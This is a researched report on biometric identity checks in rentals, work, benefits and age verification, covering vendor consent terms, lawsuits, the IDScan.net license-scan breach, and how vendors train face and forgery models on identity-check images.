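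The US Labor Department may extend identity checks well beyond gig work. *US Labor department explores digital worker identity platform for employment compliance* (Kimery, 2026) describes the department's unusually detailed request for information about a system that would combine worker identity checks with compliance checks. The department is only considering the system, but if it were adopted, a worker who failed a government-wide check could not escape the check by changing employers.

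### The driver checked for HyreCar

HyreCar, which connects vehicle owners with people who want to drive for services such as Uber and GrubHub, required an identity check before leasing Joshua Johnson a car. It hired Mitek Systems to run the check. According to Biometric Update, Johnson said that he uploaded a selfie and a photo of his license, and that Mitek stored a template for later checks. A driver who refused the check would have needed to find a car elsewhere before earning anything.

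In December 2021 he sued Mitek, but not HyreCar, in an Illinois court. He alleged that Mitek had neither told him how long it would keep his biometric data nor obtained his informed consent. He wanted to represent everyone in Illinois whom Mitek had checked for any client, a group he estimated at hundreds of people or more.

Mitek moved the case to federal court and asked the judge to send it to arbitration, a private procedure in which Johnson would have had to proceed alone. His contract with HyreCar required him to arbitrate disputes with HyreCar and with any "beneficiary" of the goods or services HyreCar provided. Mitek argued that it was a beneficiary because HyreCar paid it for its work. The appeals court disagreed in December 2022 in *Johnson v. Mitek Systems, Inc.*, reproduced on FindLaw. Under the contract, HyreCar provided cars to drivers, and Mitek received none. Mitek was a supplier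 to HyreCar, like the landlord of its offices, and had no contract with Johnson. The ruling gives other workers limited protection, since a company like HyreCar could rewrite its terms to name its verification vendor. The court also did not decide whether Johnson had consented to the use of his data.

No court answered that question. In May 2023 the plaintiffs asked to add people whom Mitek had checked for two delivery companies, Instacart and Roadie. According to Mitek's annual report, they withdrew the case on September 13, and the judge dismissed it the next day without prejudice, which left them free to sue again. The report also says that Instacart agreed in 2020 to pay Mitek $1.2 million a year, which gives some idea of the scale of such checks.

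### The hospital worker enrolled with ID.me

Latisha Skinner started work at the Ann & Robert H. Lurie Children's Hospital in Chicago in January 2020. According to Biometric Update's *ID.me finds itself accused of biometric data privacy violation*, she says the hospital required her to enroll with ID.me, a verification vendor, by giving either a face print or a voiceprint. She uploaded a photo, from which ID.me made a template.

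Skinner sued ID.me, but not the hospital, in August 2022. Her complaint concerns how long ID.me could keep the data. Shaak (2022), in *Class Action Claims Biometric Identification Vendor ID.me's Data Policy Violates Illinois Law*, explains that ID.me's policy allowed storage for up to seven and a half years after a user closed their account. Illinois requires deletion once the data has served its original purpose, and no later than three years after the person's last interaction with the company. If a worker quit after a year and closed the account that day, ID.me could have kept the template for eight and a half years after enrollment, while the law allowed at most four.

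In March 2021 ID.me added an exception for Illinois residents that follows the state's wording. Skinner argues that the exception amounted to an admission that the old policy broke the law. That inference is weak, since a company may change its terms to avoid a lawsuit, but the old retention period is a problem for ID.me either way. ID.me called her claims "without merit" and said it would defend itself vigorously. Shaak's account of the case, last updated in February 2026, lists no ruling or settlement.

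### Recorded interviews and calls

Some employers ask applicants to answer set questions on video and use software to score the recording. Whether this involves biometric data depends on what the software measures. Software that analyzes expressions has to locate and measure the face, but scoring only a transcript requires neither a voiceprint nor a face template. HireVue, a large vendor of recorded interviews, announced in 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis, so criticism of its older products may not apply to its current ones.

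The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, requires employers to explain any AI they use to analyze video interviews and to get the applicant's consent before using it. The act doesn't require them to offer another kind of interview. An applicant who refuses may not get the job and will probably never learn whether the refusal was the reason. This also makes it hard to count the people affected.

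Companies can score the words of a phone call without making a voiceprint. If they keep the audio, they can make one later, just as they can make a new face template from a stored selfie.

### Public benefits

Government agencies use verification vendors to stop thieves from claiming benefits in other people's names. *US Social Security becomes major test of digital identity at scale* (Kimery, 2026) reports 105 million online Social Security accounts, accessed mainly through ID.me and the government's own service, Login.gov. This figure does not measure the number of face scans. Agencies have a year to add Login.gov to websites for services that the White House budget office designates as high-impact, according to *White House makes Login.gov mandate final with two-year governmentwide rollout* (Kimery, 2026).

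Kuttner (2026), in *Identity Crisis*, asks why the government hires "a for-profit monopoly company" to control access to a basic public function, though "monopoly" is too strong where people can use Login.gov instead. The role of private companies is still growing. ID.me and Plaid now offer agencies a joint check of the claimant and the bank account that will receive the money, according to Open Banking Expo's *ID.me partners with Plaid to improve disbursement of US government benefit payments* (2026). Plaid, which already checks renters, will therefore have a role in benefit payments too.

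The clearest record of how failed checks affect applicants comes from the pandemic, when more than half of US states hired ID.me to screen unemployment claims. ID.me offered video calls and in-person checks as well as the automated selfie. But applicants in Colorado reportedly waited up to ten hours for help, and some in Florida could not get into their accounts for up to six weeks, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2022). In January 2021, California froze payments on 1.4 million accounts after introducing ID.me. The letter relies largely on news reports for these figures and doesn't show how many of the frozen accounts belonged to honest claimants.

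ID.me also described the check inaccurately. On January 24, 2022, ID.me (2022) stated that it "does not use 1:many facial recognition", which it called "more complex and problematic". Its chief executive, Blake Hall, had compared the system to a bank teller looking at a photo ID, according to Axios' *ID.me CEO apologizes for misstatements on IRS facial recognition* (2022). Two days after the statement, Hall admitted that ID.me did run a one-to-many search on selfies for government programs that organized criminals had targeted. The House Oversight Committee wrote that leaked messages suggested an engineer had already raised the discrepancy inside the company.

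Like Plaid's duplicate search, this one can catch a thief who uses one face under several names, but a false match makes an honest claimant look like a criminal. Suppose the search covered seven million faces. At a false match rate of one in a million, each honest new claimant would match seven strangers on average. At one in a billion, about 0.7 percent would match someone, or 7,000 in every million. ID.me had not disclosed which databases it searched, so the real figure could be much lower or higher. According to Krebs on Security (2022), senators who asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate ID.me warned that Black and Asian Americans could be disproportionately likely to lose benefits this way.

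The IRS changed course within weeks. By then, nearly seven million Americans had given their biometric data to ID.me and the IRS, although Biometric Update points out that taxpayers never needed a face scan to collect a refund. The IRS promised an alternative to the selfie, told ID.me to stop the one-to-many search in its checks, and gave it until March 11, 2022 to destroy the selfies and videos it had collected. ID.me could still keep data it had flagged as suspicious, an exception that matters most to honest people whom the software had wrongly flagged.

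### Online age checks

Legislatures have made age checks a condition of using some websites. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires sites to verify that visitors are adults if a large share of their content is pornography. The UK has required "highly effective" checks for pornography since July 2025, and Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025. These laws make websites responsible for the checks, and the websites usually hire vendors to do them.

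An age check does not have to identify anyone. Software can estimate age from a selfie without comparing it with another picture, so it does not need a template. But the estimates can be several years off, so a site that must exclude people under 18 may accept only faces that look at least 25. A 20-year-old will usually fail and have to prove their age another way, often with an ID.

Alternatives to scans are more common for online services than at work. UK sites can check age by credit card or through a mobile phone operator, and Australian platforms may not make a government ID the only option. People who refuse lose access to the site, which for most is a much smaller loss than a wage. Complying also carries a risk. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor. The users had submitted the photos to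 dispute decisions about their age.

### What refusal costs in each setting

| Setting | Who requires the scan | Another route in practice | Cost of refusing or failing | Known scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-guided rental tour | Landlord or rental platform | A tour with an agent, if offered | The home, or a delay that loses it | 12 of 16 homes in one reporter's search |
| Time clock | Employer | A PIN or card, if the employer agrees | Possibly the job | Over 700 workers in the Enterprise case |
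| Gig-work selfie | Platform | Human review, still with a selfie | Days of income, or the account | All active US Uber drivers and couriers in 2025 |
| Car for gig work | Car rental platform | A car from elsewhere | The car and the work that depends on it | At least hundreds, by Johnson's estimate |
| Recorded interview | Employer | A live interview, if offered | The chance of a job | Unknown |
| Public benefits | Government agency | Video call or visit, sometimes after a long wait | Weeks without payments, or the benefit | Nearly 7 million people at the IRS by early 2022 |
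| Online age check | Website, under a legal duty | Often a credit card or an ID | Access to the site | Unknown |

How hard it is to refuse a scan also depends on when the demand comes. An applicant who learns of a fingerprint clock before accepting a job can still compare offers, but Skinner says she had to enroll as she started hers. An Uber driver may have bought a car for the work years before the company asked everyone to verify again. Refusing is much easier on LinkedIn, where most members can skip the identity check by Persona and keep their accounts.

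## What the consent screen allows and where the data go

Before the scan, people usually have to accept the verification vendor's policy, often without having heard of the vendor. One such policy (Entrust, 2025) applies to everyone in the United States who uses Entrust's identity checks, formerly sold as Onfido. It overrides Entrust's other terms where they conflict.

### What "Accept" covers at Entrust

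By clicking "Accept", the user confirms that they have read and accepted both the policy and the separate Terms of Service, and that they are not in a place where the law forbids the service. The user also consents to Entrust, its client and its providers using their biometric and other personal data, and releases all three from any claims related to the biometric data, photos, video or audio. Because one button covers all of this, a renter who objects only to the release has to decline the whole check.

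The consent covers five purposes. Entrust may compare the selfie with the ID, compare later selfies with a reference image, and test whether the person and the document are genuine. It may also look for fraud, including by checking whether it has verified the person before and looking for signs of "coercion or social engineering". Coercion here presumably refers to a criminal forcing someone to complete the check, not to a landlord requiring a scan before a tour.

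The fifth purpose is to improve and develop the service where the law permits, which can include training models. The check doesn't require training, since a client can opt out of it and still have its users verified, but the consent screen doesn't offer users that choice.

Entrust promises not to sell, lease or trade biometric data. It also promises not to "otherwise profit" from the data, except for the purposes in its policy. One of those purposes is product improvement, so Entrust can earn money from a product it improved with people's face data.

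Entrust keeps templates for at most 365 days after the user submits the images, and photos, video and audio for up to three years. It may therefore hold a selfie for about two years after deleting the template. The policy bars Entrust from using the biometric data during that time, but a thief who copied the selfie could make a new template from it.

The 365 days are a maximum. Entrust (2026) says in a product privacy notice of July 2026 that it does not store the templates after an ordinary comparison. It keeps them when the client has ordered a service that needs them, such as a search for repeat applicants or a face login. The renter would have to know which services the landlord bought to know which rule applies.

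If the user declines, Entrust does not extract a face template or verify them. But it may keep any photos they have already submitted, such as a renter's picture of a license, for up to three years, the same limit that applies to users who accept.

Someone who accepts and later changes their mind must contact the client as the client's privacy policy describes. A rejected applicant would have to ask the landlord who turned them down. Entrust disclaims responsibility for what its clients and providers do. If a selfie leaked from a landlord's system, Entrust could cite this disclaimer and the landlord could cite the release. A court might refuse to enforce so broad a release, and it is disputed whether clicking to accept is valid consent.

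### How Persona and Plaid differ

Persona differs from Entrust most clearly on model training. According to Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), which covers checks it runs on a client's behalf, the company does not use personal data to train AI or other models.

Persona may keep templates for longer. Depending on the client's instructions, it destroys them when the check is complete or within three years of the person's last interaction with Persona. Entrust counts from the day the user submits the images, so a second check doesn't extend the first deadline, but at Persona it might. If someone passed a check in January 2026 and another in January 2028, Persona's wording would allow it to keep the first template until January 2031. For age checks, Persona by default deletes everything as soon as it has a result, though clients can ask it to keep some data to investigate fraud.

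US residents keep their claims against Persona but agree to bring any dispute alone and not as part of a class action. The waiver, which Persona links to near the top of its policy, covers past and future disputes, including disputes with Persona's clients if Persona could be liable. It doesn't send ordinary disputes to arbitration, so a renter can still go to court, but suing alone is often of little use when the sum is small. In the Enterprise fingerprint case, the settlement came to at most about $720 per worker, and few lawyers would take on a single claim of that size.

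Persona is sometimes the controller, the company that decides why and how to use the data. Its *Controller Privacy Policy* (2026) covers checks for certain partners, including LinkedIn and the job site Indeed. The limit for keeping templates is again three years, or two for people who tell Persona they live in Colorado. Persona also offers a wallet in which people store their identity details for reuse. For the wallet, it deletes the template after each check, so repeat verification doesn't always require the vendor to keep one.

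Plaid's clients can also control deletion, as Funnel Leasing does for its renters. So with all three vendors, a renter who wants to know how long a company will keep their facial data may have to ask the client as well as the vendor.

### What clients and subprocessors receive

The client can receive much more than a pass or fail result. One of Entrust's document checks records a 1.5-second video of the ID, which Entrust doesn't use in the check and stores only for the client to view. For face logins, Entrust puts the template in an encrypted token, and the client may store a copy on its own systems or on the user's device. Entrust's deletion schedule doesn't cover copies that a client keeps, and Entrust advises users to read the client's policy to find out how long it keeps them.

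Employers often connect the check to a login system such as Okta or Microsoft Entra. Entrust sends these systems the result and, if the employer chooses, a few identity details, but no ID images or biometric data.

Entrust names two outside providers for biometric data from US users. A Microsoft subsidiary in Ireland converts speech to text, and Amazon Web Services does the same and provides storage. Persona names Amazon, Google Cloud and the database company MongoDB. Entrust also uses outsourcing firms whose staff review checks by hand and may see the images.

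### Queries to credit agencies and data brokers

These vendors deny selling biometric data, and nothing in their policies contradicts them. However, when a client orders a records check, the vendor sends the person's name and often their birth date, address, phone number or Social Security number to an outside database. The database returns a match, a mismatch or further information. The vendor usually doesn't send facial data, but in some countries Entrust can also compare biometric data with a government database if the client asks.

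Entrust's sources include voter and driver registers, police databases, credit agencies, utilities and phone companies. If a client orders ongoing monitoring, Entrust keeps searching watchlists, sanctions lists and negative news coverage for the person's name every 24 hours after the check. One application could lead to 365 searches in a year, any of which could return results about someone else with the same name.

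Persona says it does not sell or share personal data with third parties, but it also lists background check providers, private records databases and consumer reporting services among the companies to which it may disclose data. The two statements are compatible if Persona uses "share" in the narrow sense of California's privacy law, to mean passing on data for targeted advertising, though few renters would read the word that way.

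The query may give the outside database new information, such as a new address or phone number. Persona states that it never tells its data sources the purpose of a check. The source's contract with the vendor determines whether it may add the details to its own files, and the renter doesn't see that contract.

Clients can also order checks of the user's phone or computer. Entrust and its data partners may then record the device's model, battery status and motion sensors, how the user moves the pointer, and whether they paste in large amounts of text. They use this to calculate a risk score. A fraudster who fills in many applications pastes more than most people, but an honest renter applying for a tenth apartment might too.

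Some data brokers own verification products. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells identity and public records data, bought IDVerse, a vendor of document and face checks, in 2025. LexisNexis also supplied the eviction records in the TransUnion case. Such a company can receive a person's license and current address through a check while selling records about the same person. It has an opportunity and a motive to combine the two, but owning both businesses is not evidence that it does so.

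A data flow to Mastercard is better documented. If a client chooses the Mastercard Identity service, Entrust checks the applicant's name, postal address, email, phone number and IP address, but not their face, against signals from Mastercard's network to judge whether they are genuine.

### Fraud checks across clients

A fraudster caught by one landlord can try another, so vendors have a reason to compare faces across clients. Entrust and Plaid both search for repeat faces only among a single client's users. But Entrust's consent wording is broader than its current product. It covers checking whether Entrust has "previously verified your identity", without specifying for whom, so Entrust could argue that people have already agreed to a wider search.

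For devices, email addresses and phone numbers, however, Entrust can tell a client whether there is a history of suspected fraud, and it does not restrict that history to the client's own users.

ID.me's face search is the closest documented case of a search across clients, because the company worked for many agencies at once. But it had not disclosed which databases it searched.

Pooling faces would catch more repeat fraudsters but also wrongly flag more honest people. In the earlier example, with a gallery of 50,000 faces and a false match rate of one in a million, about one honest newcomer in 20 was matched to a stranger. If 20 clients with galleries of that size pooled them, the combined gallery would hold a million faces and the share would rise to about 63 percent (1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰), unless the vendor raised the match threshold.

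In the UK, Persona shares the personal data it holds as a controller with fraud-prevention agencies. It warns that people may be refused services, finance or employment if fraud is detected. Persona doesn't say whether the shared data include faces. Even if they don't, a mistaken fraud report from one company could lead another to refuse someone a job.

### Police, courts and buyers

Entrust refers police who want information about a check to the client, and discloses the information itself only if the client directs it to or the law requires it. A landlord who wanted to help the police could therefore have Entrust release details of a check without a court order. Entrust's US policy is stricter about biometric data, which it releases to authorities when a law, warrant or subpoena requires it. Persona, as a controller, also allows itself to disclose personal data to prevent fraud or serious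 injury.

Entrust routinely sends documents to one police database, Amberhill, which is run by London's Metropolitan Police. Clients can ask Entrust to check whether an ID has been reported lost, stolen or forged. If it has, Entrust may send a copy to Amberhill, and the police may keep it. This helps to identify forgers, but it also means the police may keep a photo of the rightful owner of a stolen license.

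Both companies may disclose personal data in a merger, sale or bankruptcy, and Entrust may also disclose them to potential buyers. Entrust's US policy doesn't list a sale among the permitted reasons for disclosing biometric data. That may not matter much if a buyer takes over the whole company, because the data then stay with the company under its new owner. This happened to Onfido's users when Entrust bought Onfido in 2024.

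### The theft of license scans from IDScan.net

Scans of identity documents can be stolen and sold, whatever their owners consented to. On August 31, 2026, a source told the security journalist Brian Krebs that a new user on a Russian cybercrime forum was offering scans of North Americans' identity documents. The seller had posted Krebs's Virginia license as a free sample. Krebs (2026) reported that the service, called Nexus, advertised more than 153 million driver's licenses, 10 million ID cards, three million travel documents and 579,000 medical cards.

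Krebs tested these figures by running a blank search. It returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each, or about 172 million records, which fits the advertised total. The number of licenses also grew by nearly 400,000 in a day, so the thieves still seemed to be adding scans.

To find the source, Krebs asked more than a dozen friends and relatives for permission to look them up. Nine were in the database, and all nine had been traveling on or near the dates in their files. Krebs first suspected airports, but the database seemed to hold no passports, and he had shown his passport, not his license, at security that day. He and his mother had handed their licenses to a Hertz clerk at the same time, and their scans were timestamped seconds apart. Two federal employees who helped Krebs had also shown other ID at airport security, then handed over their licenses to rent from Hertz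 later the same day.

Another person in the database, the security researcher Zach Edwards, had not rented a car. He was sure of only one place that had scanned his license, a Las Vegas cannabis dispensary called Planet 13. IDScan.net, a verification vendor in Louisiana, had announced an exclusive agreement with Planet 13 in 2022 and listed Hertz as a client. Its machines scan IDs in infrared and ultraviolet light, and Krebs's stolen file contained both kinds of image. Together these clues made a strong case that IDScan.net was the source, though none proved it alone. The FBI opened an investigation on September 1. Nexus went offline shortly after Krebs published his report.

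IDScan.net posted a notice on September 4 that an intruder "may have accessed and/or copied" customer information (Markovic, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after 153 million driver’s licenses leak on dark web*). *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the page instructed search engines not to list it. People who had never heard of IDScan.net were therefore unlikely to find the notice.

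The September 29 version of IDScan.net's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) drops the earlier "may" and confirms that an intruder had access to part of the company's cloud between April 4 and September 2. It says the breach affected only VeriScan, the company's platform for scanning IDs. MRI Software sends renters' IDs and selfies to IDScan.net, which has not confirmed that any rental checks were affected.

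### What remains unconfirmed

The number of victims is still uncertain. On September 17, IDScan.net gave the Illinois attorney general a preliminary estimate of 13 to 15 million people, according to *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026). A filing described in *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) lists 13 million. IDScan.net did not explain how it reached its estimate and has not seen the full set of stolen data.

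The estimate and the advertised total could both be right if Nexus counted scans and IDScan.net counted people. That would mean 10 to 12 scans per person, which is plausible for a regular at a dispensary but high for someone who rents a car once a year. The United States has roughly 240 million licensed drivers, so if 15 million people were affected, about one driver in 16 would be in the database. In a small test, Krebs found nine among little more than a dozen friends and relatives. They are not a random sample, and some had traveled together, but the gap is large enough to make the company's estimate look low.

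The start date is also in doubt. The sellers claimed to have been copying data for over a year, but IDScan.net's dates allow for only five months. Krebs's license was scanned in June 2025, when he picked up a rental car. Either the intruder got in before April 2026, or the scan was still on the server at least nine months later, in which case deleting old scans would have protected him.

IDScan.net lists names, contact details, birth dates and ID numbers among the data that may have been exposed, but not photographs. Krebs saw images of licenses for sale, although not every record had them. There is no evidence that the thieves took face templates, though they could make them from clear license photos. Victims can't replace their faces as they can a license number. Larry Baldwin, a security researcher who found his own license on Nexus, told Krebs that this endangers people in hiding, such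 as those fleeing domestic violence or in witness protection.

IDScan.net knows of no misuse of the data so far. Nobody has publicly identified the thieves, and they may still have copies. The company told Illinois that "full access to the information required payment", which Whittaker took to imply a ransom demand. The phrase could also mean that Nexus charged its customers for records.

### Investigations and lawsuits since the theft

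Customers had filed at least four proposed class actions against IDScan.net in a Louisiana federal court by September 7, according to eSecurity Planet's *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Driver’s License Breach* (2026). These are separate from an Illinois suit over the company's rental checks. Another proposed class action, against IDScan.net's client Planet 13, alleges that the client scanned thousands of customers' IDs at its Las Vegas store and that the images ended up on the dark web, according to Law360's *Pot Co. Planet 13 Sued Over Alleged ID Scan Data Breach*. People who handed a card to a clerk, as Krebs did, may never have seen a consent screen, so the companies would find it harder to argue that these customers had released their claims.

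On September 21, Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, announced an investigation into IDScan.net's security and whether the company notified victims adequately (Smalley, 2026, *Canadian regulator opens probe of IDScan for allegedly violating data privacy laws*). About 1.1 million of the licenses on Nexus were Canadian.

On November 23, six members of Congress from both parties wrote to the ID verification companies IDScan.net, Persona, ID.me, Clear Secure and Intellicheck. The lawmakers asked how the companies secure, share and retain data, and urged them to collect and keep less of it. They also warned that foreign adversaries could use commercial data linked to government IDs to infer how Americans behave (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*).

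Outsiders would struggle to check whether the companies follow that advice. *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026) describes a study of more than two dozen vendors of ID-checking kiosks. Many published nothing about how they handle and retain images, and they often left those decisions to the businesses that use the kiosks.

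## How scans become training data

A vendor that keeps the images from its identity checks can train its own AI models on them. Entrust confirms in its documents that it does this, and Onfido did so before Entrust bought it. There is much less evidence that scans reach AI developers at other companies.

### Why vendors want these images

To train a model that compares faces, a developer needs several pictures of each person and labels showing which pictures match. An identity check supplies both pictures and labels, because the selfie and the photo on the license show the same person unless an impostor got through. The ID also gives the holder's birth date and the place that issued it, so the developer can test whether the model works equally well for different groups.

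Such pairs are hard to get elsewhere. The celebrity photos common on the web look little like a small, compressed ID photo taken years before the selfie. Shi and Jain (2018), in *DocFace+*, tested how much a matcher built for such pairs could improve on a general one. They had photos from the chips of 53,591 Chinese identity cards, with at least one selfie of each cardholder. They set each matcher's threshold so that one in 1,000 pairs of different people would pass. SphereFace, a public matcher for general photos, then recognized 59.29 percent of the genuine pairs, while DocFace+, trained on ID photos and selfies, recognized 97.51 percent.

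The data may not explain the whole gain. DocFace+ also used a new training method, and Shi and Jain tested it on other people from the same collection. General matchers have improved greatly since 2018 too. But Entrust listed fine-tuning on selfie-to-document comparisons among its methods in October 2025, so vendors evidently still find the pairs useful.

Outsiders can rarely get these datasets. Shi and Jain could not publish theirs for privacy reasons, and they mention another team with 2.5 million private photo pairs. For public testing, that team released pictures of only 1,262 Chinese public figures, with posed frontal photos in place of real ID photos.

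Researchers who study forged documents have the same problem. The public dataset *FantasyID* (2025) uses mock identity cards with real faces and invented personal details, which avoided the legal problems of tampering with official documents. In *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), Das, Kumar and Ramachandra found a persistent gap between public datasets and real use. When tested at a strict setting on synthetic ID cards unlike those in their training data, even the strongest public models missed more than 25 percent of the fakes.

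Das and colleagues also describe OnlyFake, a service that sold more than 10,000 AI-generated passports and licenses for about $15 each. A vendor that checks documents every day may see such forgeries soon after criminals start using them. But five of the seven commercial systems in the DHS test accepted too many fakes, so private data doesn't guarantee a good model.

### Training a document model and a liveness model

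Entrust typically starts with a model already trained on other images and fine-tunes it on its own datasets. To train a forgery detector, staff first label photographs of documents as genuine or forged. The model then receives a photograph and estimates the probability that the document is genuine. A formula called the loss function turns the model's error into a number, which is large if the model gave a high probability to the wrong answer. The training program changes the model's numerical settings slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats the process with other photographs. If many forged licenses use the same wrong font, the model can learn to react to that font without anyone writing a rule for it.

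Many of the labels come from the people who review checks. Entrust's analysts evaluate the models' outputs and oversee the labeling of training data. Separately, they review a random 3 percent of checks to find forgeries the model accepted, which they would miss if they reviewed only the documents it flagged. At 100,000 checks a month, they would review 3,000, probably including some of those forgeries. A renter's license can therefore help test a model even if it is never used to train one.

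A liveness model learns in much the same way, from selfies of real people and from attacks such as printed photos, masks and generated video. Attacks are rare, so a model can be accurate without detecting them. If one selfie in 1,000 is an attack, a model that labels every selfie real is right 99.9 percent of the time but misses every attack. To compensate, developers can show the model attacks more often than they occur, or stage attacks themselves. Ordinary users supply selfies taken in bad light on old phones, which train the model not to reject real people.

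### Training a face matcher

A face matcher has to work on people who were not in its training set. Developers commonly build one by training a network on a different task, identifying which of many thousands of known people a photo shows. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) introduced a loss function for this task called the additive angular margin.

The program crops each face to 112 by 112 pixels, and the network converts it into a template of 512 numbers. During training, the network has an extra last layer that stores another 512 numbers for each person in the training set. These act as a center around which that person's templates should gather. The program measures the angle between a new template and every center. A photo of person 1 should lie at a small angle θ₁ from that person's own center and at large angles θ₂ to θₙ from all the others. The loss for the photo is

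L = −log( e^(s·cos(θ₁ + m)) / (e^(s·cos(θ₁ + m)) + e^(s·cos θ₂) + … + e^(s·cos θₙ)) )

Here s is a scale and m is the margin. Deng and colleagues set s to 64 and m to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. Without m, the fraction would be the probability that the network assigns to the right person. Adding m lowers the fraction, so the network has to bring the template closer to its center to compensate.

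Suppose the training set contains only two people, and a template lies 40 degrees from its own center and 60 degrees from the other. Without the margin, the loss would be almost zero, so the program would barely adjust the network. The margin raises the 40 degrees to about 69 in the formula, which is more than 60. The loss is then about 8.7, and the program keeps adjusting the network to move the template toward its own center. In Deng and colleagues' training runs, the angle between photos and their own centers fell from around 90 degrees to around 30.

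After training, the developer removes the last layer. The rest of the network can produce a template for any face, so a vendor can train a model on last year's applicants and use it on this year's.

Most people supply only one ID photo and one selfie for an identity check, which is a drawback for training. This was true of 53,054 of the 53,591 people in Shi and Jain's collection, and two pictures are very few for finding a center. Shi and Jain therefore trained first on about five million web photos, mostly of celebrities, and then on the pairs. They also calculated the centers directly from people's templates instead of learning them during training. A company that checks the same drivers many times a year would collect more pictures of each person, which would make its collection more useful for training, though that is not evidence that anyone trains on it.

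### Vendors that train on their clients' checks

The best-documented case is Onfido, the vendor that the rental manager Mynd used. From July 2019 to August 2020, Onfido took part in a program in which the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises companies on new uses of personal data. Onfido wanted to check whether its face matcher worked less well for some groups and correct any disparity. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020), Onfido trained its face recognition models on images from its clients' checks, but only if the client had agreed and had guaranteed that it had given users the necessary notices.

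Onfido's *Privacy Policy* (2021) described a "substantial and unique set of images from around the world", on which the company trained models to read documents, detect forgeries and compare faces. Entrust says it still trains on users' data unless the client opts out. Its notice doesn't name the clients that opted out or give the number of people whose scans the company used. A renter whom Onfido checked for Mynd can't tell from these documents whether their face was used for training.

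The ICO concluded that Onfido was a processor while it carried out a check, but probably became a controller, responsible for that use itself, when it pooled images from many clients and decided how to train on them. The ICO advised that Onfido could probably rely on its own "legitimate interests" instead of users' consent, provided it weighed those interests against the users' interests. Onfido identified two risks to users. A later check might use a model trained on their data, and thieves could steal any images Onfido kept.

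To measure bias, Onfido grouped people by the country that issued their ID. The ICO thought these labels probably revealed ethnic origin and so needed stricter legal protection. The ICO did not think the face data needed that protection during training, because Onfido wasn't using the data to identify anyone. Onfido called this conclusion crucial for the company.

Training a matcher might count as identification, however. A matcher trained with a loss like ArcFace's learns by deciding which person in the training set a photo shows, and ICO (2024) wrote in its later guidance on biometric recognition that a company can be uniquely identifying people even if it never links their faces to a name. Whether training counts as identification has no direct effect on the person in the photo.

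Users could object to the training, but they first had to learn that Onfido existed. Clients often kept Onfido's name off the screen that captured the images, and Onfido usually had no email address for users. Anyone who wrote to Onfido had to identify themselves. Onfido then put them in touch with the client, which could delete the images, though a model might already have trained on them by then.

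A good argument for letting vendors train on real users' data is that a more varied training set can reduce errors on groups that were rare in earlier training data. Onfido told the ICO that its attempts to reduce bias appeared successful. The ICO's report doesn't include error rates from before and after those attempts, so it is little help in judging how much users gained.

It is also unclear how many other vendors do the same. Violaris wrote in *Interpreting the New ICO Guidance on Biometrics* that the ICO calls the reuse of biometric data for training "common". The law firm Pinsent Masons summarizes the guidance more cautiously, writing that AI providers commonly *want* to develop their models with customers' data. Violaris is a lawyer at IDVerse, a competing vendor, and advises buyers to choose technology trained entirely on generated data, so IDVerse gains if they distrust its rivals.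 Violaris also wrote that the ICO had never before publicly treated such vendors as controllers, but the ICO had done so in the Onfido report. Plaintiffs in Illinois allege that other vendors used the plaintiffs' licenses for training.

### The dispute over Persona

In February 2026, a blog post set off a dispute over whether Persona trains its AI on passports. The Local Stack's *I Verified My LinkedIn Identity. Here's What I Actually Handed Over* describes scanning a passport and taking a selfie to get a verification badge, then reading Persona's privacy policy of May 8, 2025. According to the post, a table on page 6 of the policy listed two uses beyond the identity check. Persona could train its AI on images of identity documents so that it would recognize passports from different countries, and could use selfies to "identify improvements in the Service". The legal basis was "legitimate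 interests", not consent.

Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, denied this on LinkedIn. According to the news site SOFX, he wrote that Persona does not train AI models on the personal data it handles, and that it deletes biometric data immediately after processing and all other data within 30 days.

The blogger's reading and Song's denial could both be correct, because a privacy policy sets out what a company may do, and companies often reserve rights they don't use. The deletion periods fit this explanation. In the same policy, Persona (2025) gave itself up to six months after a person's last interaction to destroy face templates, while Song described immediate deletion. Persona also promised Illinois residents that it would not benefit from their face geometry except by providing verification and fraud prevention to LinkedIn. That promise would seem to rule out training a general face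 matcher on their templates, but not training a document model on pictures of passports, which was the blogger's main complaint.

Persona's current position is clearer. On its page *Your identity matters. So does your privacy*, the company says it does not use personal data for "any AI or model training". In its April 2026 policy for checks in which it is the controller, Persona repeats this promise for its identity wallet and for Relay, a service that confirms facts such as a user's age. The part for people who come through partner companies does not include the promise, and it refers LinkedIn members to a separate notice. The general statement should cover these people too, but they would have a firmer basis for a complaint if the policy itself included the promise.

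The blog post is therefore evidence that Persona claimed permission to train on passports, but not that it trained on them. Song's denial is hard to test because outsiders can't inspect Persona's training sets. About 100 million LinkedIn members have verified information on their profiles, though Persona is only one of several vendors LinkedIn uses, according to Social Media Today.

Social Media Today also reported that Discord ended a trial of Persona in response to the concern, though the training question may not have been Discord's only reason. Fortune (2026) covered another dispute that month over exposed Persona files, which Song described as publicly accessible front-end information and not a vulnerability.

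### Why processing by OpenAI or Anthropic is not training

The blogger was also alarmed to find OpenAI and Anthropic on Persona's list of subprocessors. Song denied that Persona uses them to verify users' identities, according to SOFX. Even if a client chooses a service that uses OpenAI or Anthropic, their models don't automatically learn from the images.

When a finished model reads a license, it runs a calculation on the photo and returns the text. The calculation uses the model's settings but does not change them, so if the company then deletes the photo and the text, nothing from either remains in the model. To train on the license, the company would have to store a copy, add it to a training set and run the separate process that changes the settings.

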